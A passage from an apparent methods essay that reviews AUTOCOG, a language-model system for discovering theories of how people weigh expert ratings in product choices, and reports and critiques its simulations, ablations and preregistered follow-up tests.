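The other system, AUTOCOG, comes from *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. Its participants see ratings of two products by experts of known reliability and choose the better product. AUTOCOG keeps only two theories at a time, each written as a program. For each theory, a language model designs an experiment and a measure of success by which that theory should beat its rival. Simulations check that 25 participants are enough for the experiment to distinguish the theories.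 After the experiments, another agent decides which theory to revise, and the replacement has to account for all the results so far.

In simulations, the researchers deliberately left the true strategy out of the two starting theories. They first used each of three well-known strategies as the true one: following the most reliable expert who prefers one product, counting the experts who favor each product, and weighting each rating by the expert's reliability. They ran AUTOCOG five times for each strategy, with five cycles per run, and measured the mean squared error in predicted choice rates. The average error fell from 0.066 for the starting theories to 0.013 for the final ones.

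The better of the two final theories in each run had an error of 0.0025, which did not differ significantly from the true strategy's error. However, the researchers picked the better theory by comparing both with the true strategy, which an investigator of a real agent can't do. When random responses replaced three quarters of the choices, the average error of the final theories rose to 0.029.

A language model may already know the standard strategies, so the researchers also tried six unusual ones. AUTOCOG found the exact mechanism of four of them, including repeating the previous choice and following the least reliable expert, in at least two of three runs. The other two, relying on a single expert and choosing against the majority, were harder, but with 20 cycles instead of five, AUTOCOG could find theories that behaved similarly.

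The researchers also changed parts of the system and counted how many of three runs recovered the true strategy.

| Version | Most reliable expert | Repeat previous choice | Least reliable expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Random experiments | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed measure of difference between theories | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random experiments and fixed measure | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In another version, a neutral agent designed the experiments instead of one that favored a theory. The neutral agent separated the theories about as well and recovered two of the strategies just as often, but it never recovered the habit of repeating the previous choice.

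Random experiments did worse here, unlike in the simulations by Musslick and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Musslick and colleagues scored predictions over all possible conditions, while the AUTOCOG team looked for the right mechanism. The evidence is also thin. Even if a change to the system made no difference, three successes in six runs would all fall on the same side of the comparison one time in ten.

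AUTOCOG could find a missing strategy because the experiments that separated its two theories also exposed errors in both. In one simulation, people weighted the ratings by reliability. Their choices fell between the predictions of the two starting theories, and the system proposed the correct strategy. A loop that started with A and B and chose only type 1 tests would not get this signal from an agent with goal C.

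With real participants, AUTOCOG produced a theory that a one-point difference between ratings has less effect when both ratings are high. The researchers preregistered three predictions and tested them on 150 new people. In one test, each product had a one-point advantage on one rating, and participants chose the product whose advantage was at the low end of the scale 58% of the time. The theory also did better than three established strategies on choices where its predictions differed from theirs. The third effect was small, at 2.9 percentage points, and its 95% interval included zero, although it passed the preregistered one-sided test.

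This follow-up used fresh data, but it did not compare the new theory with its closest rival, AUTOCOG's other final theory. That rival sorts ratings into "good enough" and "not good enough", and it had the same average error in the original run. The researchers preferred the new theory after looking at graphs of the predictions, and then tested it only against the three older strategies. An investigator who keeps tests back for goal C should use some of them to compare C with F, not only with A and B.

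Neither system reserves tests for situations where its theories agree, but an investigator could add the random and agreement blocks to either one. Making sure that the missing goal gets proposed would be harder. Prystawski and colleagues warn that if the same AI agents propose all the theories, scientists may overlook good ones that those agents are unlikely to suggest. AUTOCOG also searches only the experiments and types of model that its users allow, so it couldn't find goal C if the users left out who reads the report.
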